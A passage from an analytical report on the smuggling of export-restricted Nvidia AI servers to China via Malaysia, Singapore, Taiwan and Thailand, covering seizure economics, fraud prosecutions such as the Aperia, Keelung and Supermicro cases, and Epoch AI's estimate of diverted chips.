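Shipment records show a far smaller amount. C4ADS, an American nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, found only $13.4 million of certain Nvidia chips moving through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2022 and 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. That figure is a minimum because C4ADS counted only shipments whose records named the chips, which would exclude any that a smuggler listed as "computer components". The trade gap could be too high or too low, so it is better evidence that something large is happening than of its exact size.

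A diversion of that size would be hard to notice within Malaysia's lawful trade. Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of computer systems to Malaysia in March 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. At that rate, the two-year gap equals less than two months of these imports.

Customs has linked about $25 million of goods seized over ten months in 2026 to the syndicate, a rate of $30 million a year. The gap was $3.2 billion over 2024 and 2025, or $1.6 billion a year. The yearly seizures equal about 2 percent of the yearly gap, which gives a first idea of the odds a smuggler faces. The share would be about 4 percent if half the gap had an innocent explanation. It would also be higher if customs had made other seizures that it has not linked to this syndicate, and lower if the traffic grew in 2026 or if much of it never showed up in the gap.

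### When seizures make smuggling unprofitable

A smuggler buys servers and resells them in China for *m* times what they cost. If customs seizes a share *s* of the shipments, the smuggler still pays for all of them but sells only the rest. Expected income per dollar spent is (1 − *s*) × *m*, and the trade stops being profitable when this falls to one dollar. The break-even seizure rate is therefore 1 − 1/*m*.

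In *Diversion and resale*, Epoch AI puts resale prices at perhaps 1.5 to 2 times what the server's maker charges. Individual cases vary more widely:

| Basis for the resale price | Resale price ÷ cost | Break-even seizure rate |
|---|---|---|
| H100s at $50,000, against an original price of $44,000 | 1.14 | 12% |
| An alleged sale of 4,800 chips, bought for $180 million and sold for $230 million | 1.28 | 22% |
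| Low end of Epoch AI's range | 1.5 | 33% |
| High end of Epoch AI's range | 2 | 50% |
| An alleged sale of about 2,000 chips, bought for $50 million and sold for at least $103 million | 2.06 or more | 51% or more |

A 2 percent seizure rate is far below every figure in the table. At a resale price of 1.5 times cost, it reduces the expected profit on each dollar spent from 50 cents to 47. Malaysian customs would have to seize about a third of the traffic, roughly 17 times as much, before lost cargo alone made the trade unprofitable.

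The formula leaves out several costs. Freight hardly matters, since even at $10 a kilogram, flying a 170-kilogram server worth $400,000 would cost $1,700. Middlemen, shell companies and false papers cost more. If they add 10 percent to the smuggler's outlay, the break-even rate at 1.5 times cost falls from 33 to 27 percent.

Fines have a similar effect. If every seizure like October's led to the maximum company fine of RM20 million, the break-even rate at 1.5 times cost would be about 26 percent. The effect of a prison sentence is harder to express in money, but many people who would risk losing a cargo would not risk ten years in prison. Fines and prison sentences both depend on convictions, and Malaysia has not yet announced any in these cases.

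Seizures could also raise the resale price by making chips scarcer in China, and the break-even rate would rise with it. At the fourfold price that Russia pays China for high-priority goods, smugglers could lose three quarters of their shipments before the trade became unprofitable. Even then, enforcement might be working, because Chinese companies would be getting fewer chips at a much higher price.

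Seizures can also expose a network, which the formula does not capture. Epoch AI argues that detecting smuggling is easier than intercepting it, because catching a repeat offender once can reveal their earlier shipments. Malaysian customs says it has already linked five cases to one syndicate. Whether this leads customs to the organisers depends on what it learns from the freight forwarder and the firm it has questioned.

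### What Malaysian officials do not know

Some of the chips never pass through the free trade zone as suspicious cargo, because a Malaysian customer buys them openly. In November 2026 the Taiwanese server builder Gigabyte traced the serial numbers of a rack found in a Shanghai data centre. The rack held 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100. Gigabyte had sold it as a sample to a Malaysian buyer in late 2025, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026). The company said it had obtained every export permit it needed and had signed agreements barring resale to restricted destinations. The permit rule was already in force but did not keep the rack out of China. The serial numbers identified the buyer only after the rack was in China, where Malaysian officers could not seize it.

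The Rakyat Post also reports that the government admits it has no specific law against physically re-exporting chips. This admission is hard to reconcile with the July 2025 announcement that every export needed a permit, but it fits the directive's narrower wording. On 19 November a deputy minister promised a review of illegal re-exports, with help from customs and other enforcement agencies (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*).

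The government lacks information as well as law. "We do not even know who is importing these chips," Zafrul's successor, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament on 1 December, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. He asked Washington for a list of the importers so that officials could record who held the chips and notice if the chips left the country. *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) describes a law he is considering that would require companies planning data centres to disclose who will run them, where they will be and how many AI chips they will bring in. Chinese companies that rent chips in those data centres are a separate problem, because the chips never have to leave Malaysia.

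Compliance may cost Malaysia less than its leaders fear. The Malaysian bank CIMB estimates that a six-month disruption to data centres, with a quarter of the capacity under construction postponed, would reduce economic growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points. Malaysia has already told operators to follow BIS's November rule and says it will stop them from serving the companies Washington blacklisted.

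That rule should also produce much of the list Johari wants, because BIS will learn buyers' names from licence applications and sellers' reports. Malaysian customs could check those names against the papers in the free trade zone if BIS shares them.

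## Singapore and Taiwan: prosecuting false papers

In Malaysia, customs officers kept the servers, but nobody seems to have been charged. Singapore's prosecutors have charged five people and six companies over server sales, but its police do not seem to have announced recovering any servers. Taiwan has both seized servers and charged suspects. Neither Singapore nor Taiwan makes it a crime to send AI chips to China without permission, so prosecutors in both places have based their cases on the lies that buyers told to get the servers.

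### "Our own laws"

On 8 April 2026, a member of parliament asked whether Singapore's government was investigating local companies for possible breaches of American export controls. K Shanmugam, the home affairs minister, answered that "Singapore will only investigate and enforce breaches of our own laws" (Ministry of Home Affairs, *Investigating breaches of other countries’ export controls*, 2026). He added that the government expects companies to take other countries' rules into account and does not condone those that deliberately use their association with Singapore to get round those rules.

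Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, said in February 2025 that the country has no legal duty to enforce another government's unilateral measures but will follow internationally agreed export control regimes, according to Malay Mail's *Nvidia chips for DeepSeek?* (2025). The American chip controls are unilateral. But Singapore can act alone when it sees a strong enough reason, as it did in 2022 when it imposed its own export controls on Russia without a Security Council mandate. Russia's invasion of a smaller neighbour was presumably such a reason. Keeping AI chips from China would be much harder to justify at home.

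Singapore still helps foreign investigators. Tan See Leng, a trade minister, told parliament that customs works with American and other counterparts "to the extent our law permits", as the law firm WilmerHale's *The United States and Singapore Signal More Robust Export Control Enforcement* reports. In April 2025 the trade ministry and customs jointly advised companies to screen their customers and end users. American officials do not always use this channel. Twenty days after American prosecutors indicted people over Super Micro servers, Shanmugam said American officials had not approached his government to share information about any Singaporean involvement.

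Singapore accounted for 18 percent of Nvidia's revenue in the company's 2025 financial year, but the Singaporean government said only about 1 percent of Nvidia's chips physically came there for use in local data centres, according to The Standard's *Singapore charges one more individual with AI chip fraud*. Nvidia billed most of the remaining sales to companies in Singapore but shipped the goods elsewhere. This weakens the suspicion that Grunewald and Fist drew from the 18 percent figure. However, the 1 percent figure probably misses some chips that reach Singapore, because Nvidia's accounts record only its own sales. A chip that Dell puts in a server and sells to a Singaporean reseller may appear only as a sale to Dell.

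### The Aperia case

Singapore's largest chip case began with an anonymous tip. In February 2025 police and customs officers arrested nine people, and prosecutors charged three of them with fraud. Alan Wei was the chief executive of Aperia International, Aaron Woon was its head of sales, and Li Ming, a Chinese national, allegedly controlled another company, Luxuriate Your Life. Dell and Super Micro had supplied servers that may have contained Nvidia chips, and the servers had gone on to Malaysia. Shanmugam said he did not know whether they had stayed there, according to CNA's *2 men charged with fraud over alleged movement of Nvidia chips*. He also said that Singapore had opened the investigation without a request from any other country.

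Not knowing where the servers went would have severely weakened a smuggling charge, but it matters much less for fraud. Prosecutors have to prove that the buyers lied to the suppliers about who would use the servers, but not that the servers reached China. Each fraud charge carries a maximum sentence of 20 years in prison.

Singapore's approach still relies heavily on American law, which makes suppliers liable for diversions they know about. Suppliers therefore ask buyers to name the end user. A buyer who plans to pass the servers on must either admit it, and probably lose the sale, or lie. If the buyer lies, Singapore can punish the lie under its own penal code without taking a position on the American rule.

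By April 2026 the police had investigated 22 people and companies, and prosecutors had charged a fourth person, Jenny Lim, Aperia International's chief financial officer (Singapore Police Force, *Fourth Individual Charged In Relation To The Case Involving Fraud*, 2026). In July prosecutors added money-laundering charges and charged companies for the first time (Singapore Police Force, *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges*, 2026). On 13 November they charged a fifth person and two more companies (CNA, *Fifth person charged in Singapore over alleged fraud conspiracy*).

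| Accused | Alleged conduct | Main charges |
|---|---|---|
| Wei, Woon, Lim and three Aperia companies | Told Dell, Super Micro and Asus between November 2023 and February 2025 that an Aperia company would use the servers | Fraud; for the three individuals, also money laundering |
| Li Ming and Luxuriate Your Life | Told Super Micro in November 2023 that the company would hold the servers and lease them out | Fraud; for Li, also fraudulent trading |
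| Shi Bingzhe, Superphi and NJ Global | The two companies acquired 917 servers from Aperia International, with Shi's consent | Money laundering, 41 charges against Shi |

The police allege that Wei put about S$38 million (about US$29 million) of criminal gains towards a house worth S$55 million, which they have barred him from selling. They have also seized about S$1 million from bank accounts.

Unlike the earlier charges, the November charges extend to the next buyers in the chain. The police allege that Superphi and NJ Global had reasonable grounds to believe that the servers were the proceeds of Aperia's fraud. They do not accuse either company of lying to Dell or Super Micro. A middleman who never signed an end-user statement can therefore be prosecuted, but only if someone earlier in the chain lied.

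The 917 servers are nine times as many as Malaysian customs seized at Kuala Lumpur airport in the two large cases of 2026. If each server held eight AI chips, the total would be 7,336, but the police have not said which chips were inside. The companies bought the servers in 41 transactions over about nine months, an average of 22 per transaction.

Wei and the Aperia companies will contest every charge. The Straits Times' *Nvidia chips case* reports that their lawyers have asked the authorities to consider the "regulatory flux" at the time and the need to comply with several countries' rules. The rules were changing, since BIS had rewritten its chip controls weeks before the first alleged lie. A company that rents out computing power could also dispute whether it or its customer is the end user. That defence would be harder to make for servers it had sold outright. No trial has begun in the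 21 months since the first charges, and Shi's case returns to court on 4 January.

### What verified trust would cost a trading hub

By the time police build a fraud case, the servers are usually gone. A May essay from the National University of Singapore's Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy (2026) called for earlier checks and a move from "assumed trust" to "verified trust". It argues that Singapore's system relies on companies to be honest, but some of them now see American controls as a rival power's tool and feel little duty to obey. Profits are high and the chance of detection has been low. Officials check goods fairly well as they enter and leave the country but see little of what happens in warehouses, where smugglers can change labels and destinations.

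The essay proposes tracking high-risk goods throughout their time in Singapore, using software to detect unusual movements of shipments and stock. Chip companies and logistics firms would help design the system. The authorities could then inspect a few suspicious consignments and leave ordinary cargo alone.

Singapore depends on speed as a trading hub, and traders who face delays there can use another airport. The essay rejects stricter controls "at the cost of speed and trust" for this reason, but it does not estimate what its own system would cost or say who would pay. The cost should be bearable if the system tracks only AI servers. At 17 servers to a pallet, Aperia's 917 would have filled 54 pallets, or about six a month, and each server was probably worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. Tracking all electronics would cost far more. AI servers share customs codes with ordinary computers,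 so officials would need the suppliers' records to tell them apart.

Even with better tracking, Singapore would probably have no offence to charge if an inspector found a server about to leave for Shenzhen but nobody had lied about it. The tracking would mainly help the police catch false statements sooner.

### The Keelung servers

Taiwan took its first action against chip smuggling in May 2026. Prosecutors in Keelung, a port city near Taipei, searched 12 places and sought to detain three men suspected of forging documents to send Super Micro servers to China, Hong Kong and Macau, according to the Taipei Times' *Prosecutors seek to detain trio over AI chip smuggling* (2026). The authorities seized 50 servers reportedly bound for Hong Kong through Japan, but an earlier batch had already left on false papers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan authorities arrest three on suspicion of smuggling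 Nvidia chips to China*. Taiwan News reports that the men put false information on customs declarations and that each server has a market value of NT$10 million (about $316,000).

Investigators then turned to the suppliers' own staff. In July the authorities detained a manager surnamed Chang at Nvidia's Taiwan office, according to The Business Times' *Taiwan indicts Nvidia manager after chip smuggling probe*. On 24 August prosecutors indicted eight people over the scheme, and a ninth over money allegedly siphoned from a distributor. Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) describes the prosecutors' account of how the scheme worked.

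Super Micro and Nvidia required buyers of servers with Nvidia's B300 chips to be on Nvidia's list of approved customers, document the end user and promise not to resell. For orders of more than eight servers, staff from both companies also had to inspect the site. Flying Tiger, a Taiwanese server trader, got onto the list and ordered 130 servers, supposedly for a data centre that a company called Chief Telecom ran in Taiwan. An honest inspection would have found that Chief Telecom did not have enough electricity or bandwidth for them. Prosecutors allege that Chang told Nvidia the required checks were complete, and Super Micro then agreed to the sale.

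The eight face charges of forgery, for the false documents, and breach of trust, which covers employees who betray their employer's interests. Breach of trust covers a gap in the fraud approach, because a supplier's employee who knows the truth has not been deceived. Prosecutors want the maximum of five years in prison for four of the nine defendants, according to ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026). Prosecutors have not accused Nvidia or Super Micro of wrongdoing. Flying Tiger's owner is still at large.

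By August, prosecutors had raised the number of servers stopped in Taiwan from 50 to 56.

| Route out of Taiwan | Servers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Through Indonesia | 50 | Reached China |
| Directly to China | 16 | Reached China |
| Through Japan and Hong Kong | 8 | Reached China |
| Declared for a company in Japan | 56 | Stopped by Taiwanese customs |

Taiwan therefore stopped 43 percent of the servers in this scheme. Malaysian customs seems to catch roughly 2 percent, but the two figures are not really comparable, because Taiwan's covers a single scheme that the authorities uncovered, and nobody can count the schemes they missed.

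The smugglers may have made a profit despite losing 56 of 130 servers. Prosecutors say that Flying Tiger's owner received more than $21.2 million in illicit proceeds from the 74 servers that got through, or about $286,000 each. This is probably profit rather than revenue, because otherwise the smugglers sold scarce servers for less than their market value. If each server cost $316,000, the resale price was about 1.9 times cost. The 56 lost servers would have cost $17.7 million, leaving a profit of about $3.5 million. Criminal charges will probably worry future smugglers more than losing cargo.

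### Eight servers through Japan

Eight servers passed through Japan to Hong Kong after some of the defendants allegedly set up a company there to receive them. Japan should have been a poor choice for smugglers because it belongs to the coalition that restricts electronics exports to Russia, has practised intercepting air cargo under the Proliferation Security Initiative, and has a reputation for strict customs checks.

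A Japanese customs officer would have seen an ordinary import of eight servers from Taiwan for a local company. The buyers had told Super Micro that the servers would stay in a Taiwanese data centre, so their presence in Japan was itself suspicious, but only someone with Super Micro's records could have known that. There is no public sign that anyone warned Japan in time. In May, Japan's customs bureau and trade ministry would not say whether they had been in touch with their Taiwanese counterparts. Taiwan's first official statement on the arrests did not mention Japan, according to Asianet Newsable's *Taiwan Is Reportedly Proposing Tougher AI Chip Export Rules*.

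A country's good reputation can help a smuggler. Taiwanese officers have less reason to question a customer in Japan than one in Malaysia or Indonesia, and BIS now generally requires a licence for chips going to those two countries but not to Japan. As controls tighten in Southeast Asia, more smugglers may try routes through states that support the controls.

Still, Japan handled the fewest servers in this case. Indonesia, which has stayed out of the Proliferation Security Initiative, handled 50 of the 74. Another 16 passed through customs in Taiwan, where the buyers had obtained them, and went directly to China. Japan and Taiwan are both willing partners of the United States, so better information would probably have helped them more than stronger commitments. If Super Micro had given Taiwanese customs the serial numbers of servers sold for use in Taiwan, officers could have stopped any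 of the 130 at the border, whatever destination was on the papers.

### What Taiwan's export law leaves out

Taiwan requires a permit to export what it calls strategic high-tech commodities. Officials check the end use and end user for links to weapons proliferation, and customs stops controlled goods that have no permit, according to Taiwan's government watchdog, 監察院 (2026). Since February 2024, officers have been able to consult a database of earlier decisions on which products are controlled.

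China receives unusually light treatment under this system. The special list for China covers only 12 kinds of chipmaking equipment, while Taiwan applies a list of more than ten thousand items to other restricted destinations, as a lawmaker complained in *立委籲修法加嚴晶片輸中 龔明鑫：將重新盤點清單* (2026), a report by Taiwan's Central News Agency (中央社). A Taiwanese company may therefore need permission to send China a chipmaking machine but commit no crime by sending the finished chips. Ching-Fu Lin, a law professor, told a parliamentary hearing in November that Taiwan's control list has no equivalent of 3A090, the American entry for AI chips, according to 呂's *管制晶片走私中國 應增加罰則並管制軟體*. Taiwan does restrict exports to some named Chinese companies, including Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC, which it added in 2025.

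Prosecutors have therefore had to rely on charges over false papers, which fail if the papers are true. Suppose a trader buys used servers from a data centre that is closing, declares them as AI servers and names a private company in Shanghai as the buyer. No supplier has asked the trader to name an end user, and nobody has forged anything. The sale breaks American law, but prosecutors in Taiwan and Singapore would probably have no crime to charge. Malaysia's permit rule at least covers the chips themselves, although its weapons test leaves a similar gap.

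Such honest shipments are probably rare now. Suppliers will not knowingly sell new servers for China without a licence, so almost anyone who wants them has to lie to somebody. The gap will matter more when data centres start selling large numbers of older servers, because the original buyer may have told the truth when buying them years earlier.

### Taiwan's proposed ban

Taiwan is preparing to make the exports themselves a crime. In October its economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, said he planned to add AI servers and advanced chips to the control list, which would make it a criminal offence to send them to China without permission, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan to curb AI chip exports to China*. He gave no date. The penalty under the existing Foreign Trade Act would be up to five years in prison, a fine of about $92,500, or both, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan targets illicit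 AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms*.

American pressure is again the main reason. In a trade deal signed in 2026, the United States cut its tariffs on Taiwanese goods to 15 percent. Taiwan promised to keep its export rules consistent with American ones, including the foreign direct product rule, according to *經部擴大管制晶片輸陸* from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. It also agreed to control exports to protect national security as well as to prevent weapons proliferation. This may be the most useful promise, because it would spare Taiwan the weapons-related test that limits Malaysia's rule.

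Lawmakers from the ruling party want to go further and write the ban into the Act. Their bill, described in 聯合新聞網's *我擬限制晶片、半導體關鍵材料及零組件出口至中國大陸？*, provides for up to ten years in prison and fines of NT$5 million to NT$10 million. It would apply the same penalties to anyone who sends chips to China through a third country. The ministry does not oppose the bill but prefers to extend the list under its existing powers, a change it could make faster and revise more easily. Neither measure was in force when parliament held its hearing on 2 November, and the ministry was still working out the details.

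The proposed fines look small compared with the profits. The bill's maximum of NT$10 million is the market value of one server in the Keelung case, and the current Act's maximum is less than a third of that. Lin argued for fines tied to the value of the goods. Without that change, deterrence would have to come mostly from prison and the confiscation of profits, which the bill also includes.

Several lawyers at the hearing said that small Taiwanese companies often cannot find out whether a foreign customer resells their chips, according to 聯合新聞網's *綠委擬限制晶片、半導體材料及零組件出口至陸 台積電低調出席公聽會*. They argued that the law should therefore treat exporters who know about a diversion differently from those whom a customer has deceived. Their argument is reasonable, and the distinction would do little to weaken cases like Keelung, where prosecutors say the defendants knew what they were doing. But it would make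 cases harder to prove against sellers who avoid asking questions, unless Taiwan also punishes deliberate ignorance, as BIS does.

A ban would clearly have covered the 16 servers that went straight to China. The other 58 that got through left for Indonesia or Japan, and customs officers would still have had to find out that the servers were not staying there.

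## The Supermicro case and how many chips get through

In the Keelung case, buyers allegedly obtained 130 servers by inventing a Taiwanese end user. American prosecutors allege the same deception on a much larger scale in an indictment unsealed in March 2026. They accuse three people connected with Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), a Californian server builder, of diverting servers to China through a Southeast Asian customer that bought about $2.5 billion worth. No other chip-smuggling prosecution is nearly as large.

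### The indictment

The defendants are Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, who co-founded Super Micro and sat on its board, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* summarises the alleged scheme. Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China, and directed executives at a Southeast Asian firm, which the indictment calls Company-1, to order servers as if for the firm's own use. Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them from there to Company-1. A logistics company then repacked them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. False records given to Super Micro's compliance staff listed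 Company-1 as the end user.

Company-1 bought $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, but prosecutors do not say that all of them reached China. They put a figure only on the diversion between late April and mid-May 2025, when at least $510 million worth allegedly went there. According to an indictment passage quoted by Epoch AI, Company-1 "did not have the capacity to store or use" so many servers, and most of them went to China. If that is right, between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion worth went there in total.

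| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2023 | The alleged scheme begins, in the month BIS tightens its chip rules |
| April–May 2025 | At least $510 million of servers allegedly go to China in about three weeks |
| August 2025 | Super Micro audits Company-1, which allegedly shows it dummy servers |
| December 2025 | Sun allegedly prepares dummy servers for a Commerce Department inspection and lies to the inspecting officer |
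| March 2026 | Prosecutors unseal the indictment |
| October 2026 | Sun pleads guilty |

Sun pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. His sentencing is due in September 2027. *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang has not appeared in court. Liaw's trial has reportedly moved from November 2026 to March 2027, and the charges against him remain unproven.

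Super Micro is not a defendant. An investigation led by its independent directors found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the scheme, according to Gerut (2026).

The indictment does not name the buyer. Unnamed people told Bloomberg that Company-1 is OBON, a Bangkok firm, and that some of the servers went to the Chinese technology company Alibaba, according to The Star's *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* (2026). American authorities have not publicly accused either company. Alibaba says it has no business relationship with Super Micro or OBON and has never used banned Nvidia chips in its data centres, Quartz reports. If Bloomberg's sources are right, the buyer would have seemed credible. OBON was a public partner in Thailand's national AI strategy and presented itself as a regional cloud provider, according to The Next Web's *The Thai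 end of the Supermicro chip-smuggling case has a name* (2026).

### Why the first borders did not stop it

Customs officers catch smugglers by finding differences between a shipment and its paperwork, but on most of this route there were probably none.

| Journey | What an officer could have seen | What was allegedly false |
|---|---|---|
| United States to Taiwan | A server builder moving its own products between its own sites | Nothing on the face of it |
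| Taiwan to Company-1 | Servers going to the company that had ordered them | The claim that Company-1 would use them |
| Company-1 to China | Unmarked boxes | The hidden contents, and the lack of an American licence |

An officer in Taiwan who opened every crate would have found the servers listed on the invoice, addressed to a real customer who had paid for them. Assuming the buyer was in Thailand, the officer would also have had no licence to check, because BIS did not generally require one for chips going there until November 2026. The lie was about what the customer would do later, which inspecting cargo cannot reveal.

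The boxes became suspicious only when they left Company-1's country. A customs officer there would have needed a reason to open them and a law that allowed seizure. Thailand stopped a North Korean arms shipment in 2009 after receiving American intelligence, but the Justice Department's account of the Supermicro case mentions no tip to any customs service.

The cargo was large enough to notice if anyone had been looking for it. Epoch AI estimates that the $2.5 billion bought about 80,000 chips, which is about $31,000 per chip with the server included. At that price, $510 million would buy about 16,300 chips, or about 2,040 eight-chip servers. If each server weighed as much as Nvidia's H100 server, the cargo came to nearly 350 tonnes, enough to fill a little over three 777 Freighters in about three weeks. Malaysian customs seized 102 servers in its two large cases of 2026, about a twentieth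 of the estimated 2,040.

Once the servers had arrived, Super Micro and the Commerce Department both tried to check on them by visiting the buyer and counting them. The defendants allegedly staged thousands of non-working dummy servers where Company-1 was supposed to be keeping the real ones. Before the Commerce visit, surveillance cameras recorded Sun and a broker using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto the dummies and their boxes. Comparing the stickers with a sales list might not have exposed the dummies, but switching the machines on would have.

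One of Super Micro's auditors may not have inspected the servers at all. According to the indictment, as quoted in *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion* (Scannell, 2026), he was "off-site enjoying entertainment paid for" by Company-1 while Sun sent him photographs and videos of the staged servers. In both this case and Keelung, prosecutors say that insiders at the supplier helped defeat its checks. Customs services and foreign governments rely on those checks when they accept an end-user statement, so a corrupt employee in California or Taipei can mislead officials in several countries.

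### A hundred megawatts

American officials say OBON lacked the roughly 100 megawatts of data-centre space it would have needed to run the servers, according to *NVIDIA's Smuggling Problem Is Getting Worse* (Dent, 2026). The arithmetic supports their figure, since 80,000 chips fill 10,000 servers, which need 102 megawatts before cooling at the 10.2 kilowatts an H100 server can draw. Anyone with the order book and a list of the buyer's sites could have made this calculation.

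Nvidia replied that this was not a "red flag", BIS's term for a sign that obliges a seller to ask questions. The reply has some merit, since cloud companies often order chips before their buildings are finished, and a seller that refused all such orders would lose honest customers. Company-1 also bought from Super Micro rather than directly from Nvidia. But a buyer waiting for a building can say where it is and when its power will be connected. A missing data centre becomes more suspicious with each order, and Company-1 kept ordering over two years.

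In its broader defence, Nvidia told Gerut that its due diligence had led to prosecutions of would-be smugglers, and that diversion is "a recipe for failure" because the company gives no service or support to diverted systems. The second claim is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's evidence, which suggests that Chinese buyers pay one and a half to two times the maker's price for unsupported machines.

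In 2025 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, went further and said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". He argued that servers as tall as a wardrobe and as heavy as an elephant were implausible to smuggle. That may describe Nvidia's largest racks, but an eight-chip H100 server weighs 170 kilograms in its packaging. A Gigabyte rack also got from a Malaysian customer to Shanghai, and the company told reporters that it did not know how, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan’s Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer*.

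A New York Times examination, published in The Business Times as *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose*, found that about three dozen of Nvidia's 42,000 employees work on its global trade compliance team. Its clearest example of failure is Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company with data centres in Malaysia. Nvidia says that by the summer of 2025 it had put Megaspeed on a list of firms it would not deal with, but shipping records show that more than $800 million of equipment containing Nvidia chips reached the company over the next eight months. Other firms may have supplied some of it, which would mean that Nvidia's list did not bind the companies that build its chips into servers.

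Nvidia now plans to require a tracking tool in some data centres abroad and to hire three compliance and security officers who will report to Huang, according to The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026). BIS's new licence requirement for Thailand may matter more, because it lets licensing officers ask about the data centre before anything ships, while customs officers can check only the shipment itself.

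### Epoch AI's count of diverted chips

Undetected smuggling leaves no record, so any total has to be an estimate. The most detailed one, published by Epoch AI in April 2026, is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled to China through the end of 2025, with a 90 percent chance that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The central estimate equals about a third of China's total AI computing power and three quarters of what Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. It covers only chips that physically entered China, not those that Chinese companies rent abroad.

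Every smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain and then reach a user in China, so Epoch AI estimated the amount of smuggling twice, once from evidence of diversion and once from evidence of resale.

Analysts listed every public allegation of chip diversion from 2024 and 2025, except attempts known to have failed. The dozen entries total about 282,000 H100-equivalents.

| Alleged source | Chips | H100-equivalents |
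|---|---|---|
| Super Micro and Company-1 | about 80,000 | about 141,000 |
| Megaspeed | up to 50,000 | about 111,000 |
| Aperia | about 10,000 | about 10,000 |
| Li Ming | about 5,600 | about 5,600 |
| A broker called "Mike" | 4,800 | 4,800 |
| Seven smaller cases | about 8,000 | about 8,000 |

Two cases make up 89 percent of the total, and the second, Megaspeed, is doubtful. By November 2025 Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia had catalogued only about 86,000 at its sites. The other 50,000 or so could be in China, in storage or in buildings Nvidia did not visit.

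American investigators have known about Megaspeed since 2024. They inspected it with Singaporean officials in June 2025, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*, but Washington did not blacklist it until November 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that Malaysia's prime minister says there is no evidence that the hardware left his country, and that Megaspeed, which denies wrongdoing, has hired an American law firm to audit its stock. However, The Straits Times describes Chinese central bank records in which companies linked to Megaspeed's former head, Alice Huang, raised money against up to $270 million of AI equipment. Much of it was listed at the Shanghai data centre where the Gigabyte rack was found.

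Epoch AI allows for this uncertainty by assuming that between none and all of Megaspeed's missing chips went to China, and that between half and all of Company-1's purchases did. It then subtracts about a fifth for allegations that prove false or exaggerated. The last and largest adjustment is to divide what remains by a detection rate, the share of all smuggling that has become publicly known.

### The detection rate decides the answer

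Nobody has measured the detection rate for smuggled chips. Epoch AI uses a middle value of 25 percent and a range of 10 to 80 percent, though one of its notes puts the top at 60 percent. It bases these figures partly on studies suggesting that authorities detect about 25 percent of tax evasion and 33 percent of corporate fraud. It expects chip smuggling to be easier to detect than drug smuggling because one arrest can expose earlier deals.

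A rough calculation, simpler than Epoch AI's simulation, illustrates the effect. If three quarters of Company-1's servers and half of Megaspeed's missing chips reached China, the total, including the smaller cases, would be about 190,000 H100-equivalents. Subtracting a fifth leaves about 150,000.

| Assumed detection rate | Implied total smuggled, in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| 10% | About 1.5 million |
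| 25% | About 610,000 |
| 80% | About 190,000 |

Epoch AI's simulation of the diversion evidence gives a middle value of 530,000 and a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million, almost exactly the spread in the table. Uncertainty about Megaspeed affects the total much less. At a detection rate of 25 percent, the total would be about 430,000 if none of its missing chips went to China and about 790,000 if all did.

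A 25 percent detection rate implies three undetected chips for every detected one. Since two schemes supply most of the detected chips, there would have to be either about six more schemes of that size that nobody had found by April 2026, or a very large number of small ones. Six more would be surprising, because big schemes should be easier to detect. A buyer of 80,000 chips attracts audits and needs 100 megawatts of power, unlike a trader with 50 chips. The share of chips detected could therefore be well above 25 percent, and the true total could be below Epoch AI's middle estimate.

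But four people familiar with BIS's enforcement arm told CBS News that dozens of investigations into transfers of Nvidia chips to China nearly stopped in 2025 because of interference by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and others (*Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say*). One source put the number of cases at 50 or 60. A spokesman for Lutnick called allegations of interference "completely false". The Super Micro case also began at BIS, and a former law enforcement official suggested that investigators brought in the FBI because they were blocked.

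If the sources are right, officials suspected far more schemes than the dozen that Epoch AI could list. Some of the suspicions were surely mistaken, and some of the 50 or 60 cases probably involve Super Micro and Megaspeed. But tax and fraud authorities normally pursue the cases they find, so their detection rates could be too high to apply to chips in a period when BIS did not pursue its cases. Neither argument is strong enough to justify replacing 25 percent with another number.

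New prosecutions will not quickly settle how many chips get through. In early October, American prosecutors charged a Californian man with sending $300 million of AI servers to China, Constantin reports. A new case raises the detected total, but Epoch AI's estimate already includes an allowance for cases like it. Only a long run of cases, or a long period without any, would show whether that allowance is too small or too large.

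### Counting sellers in China

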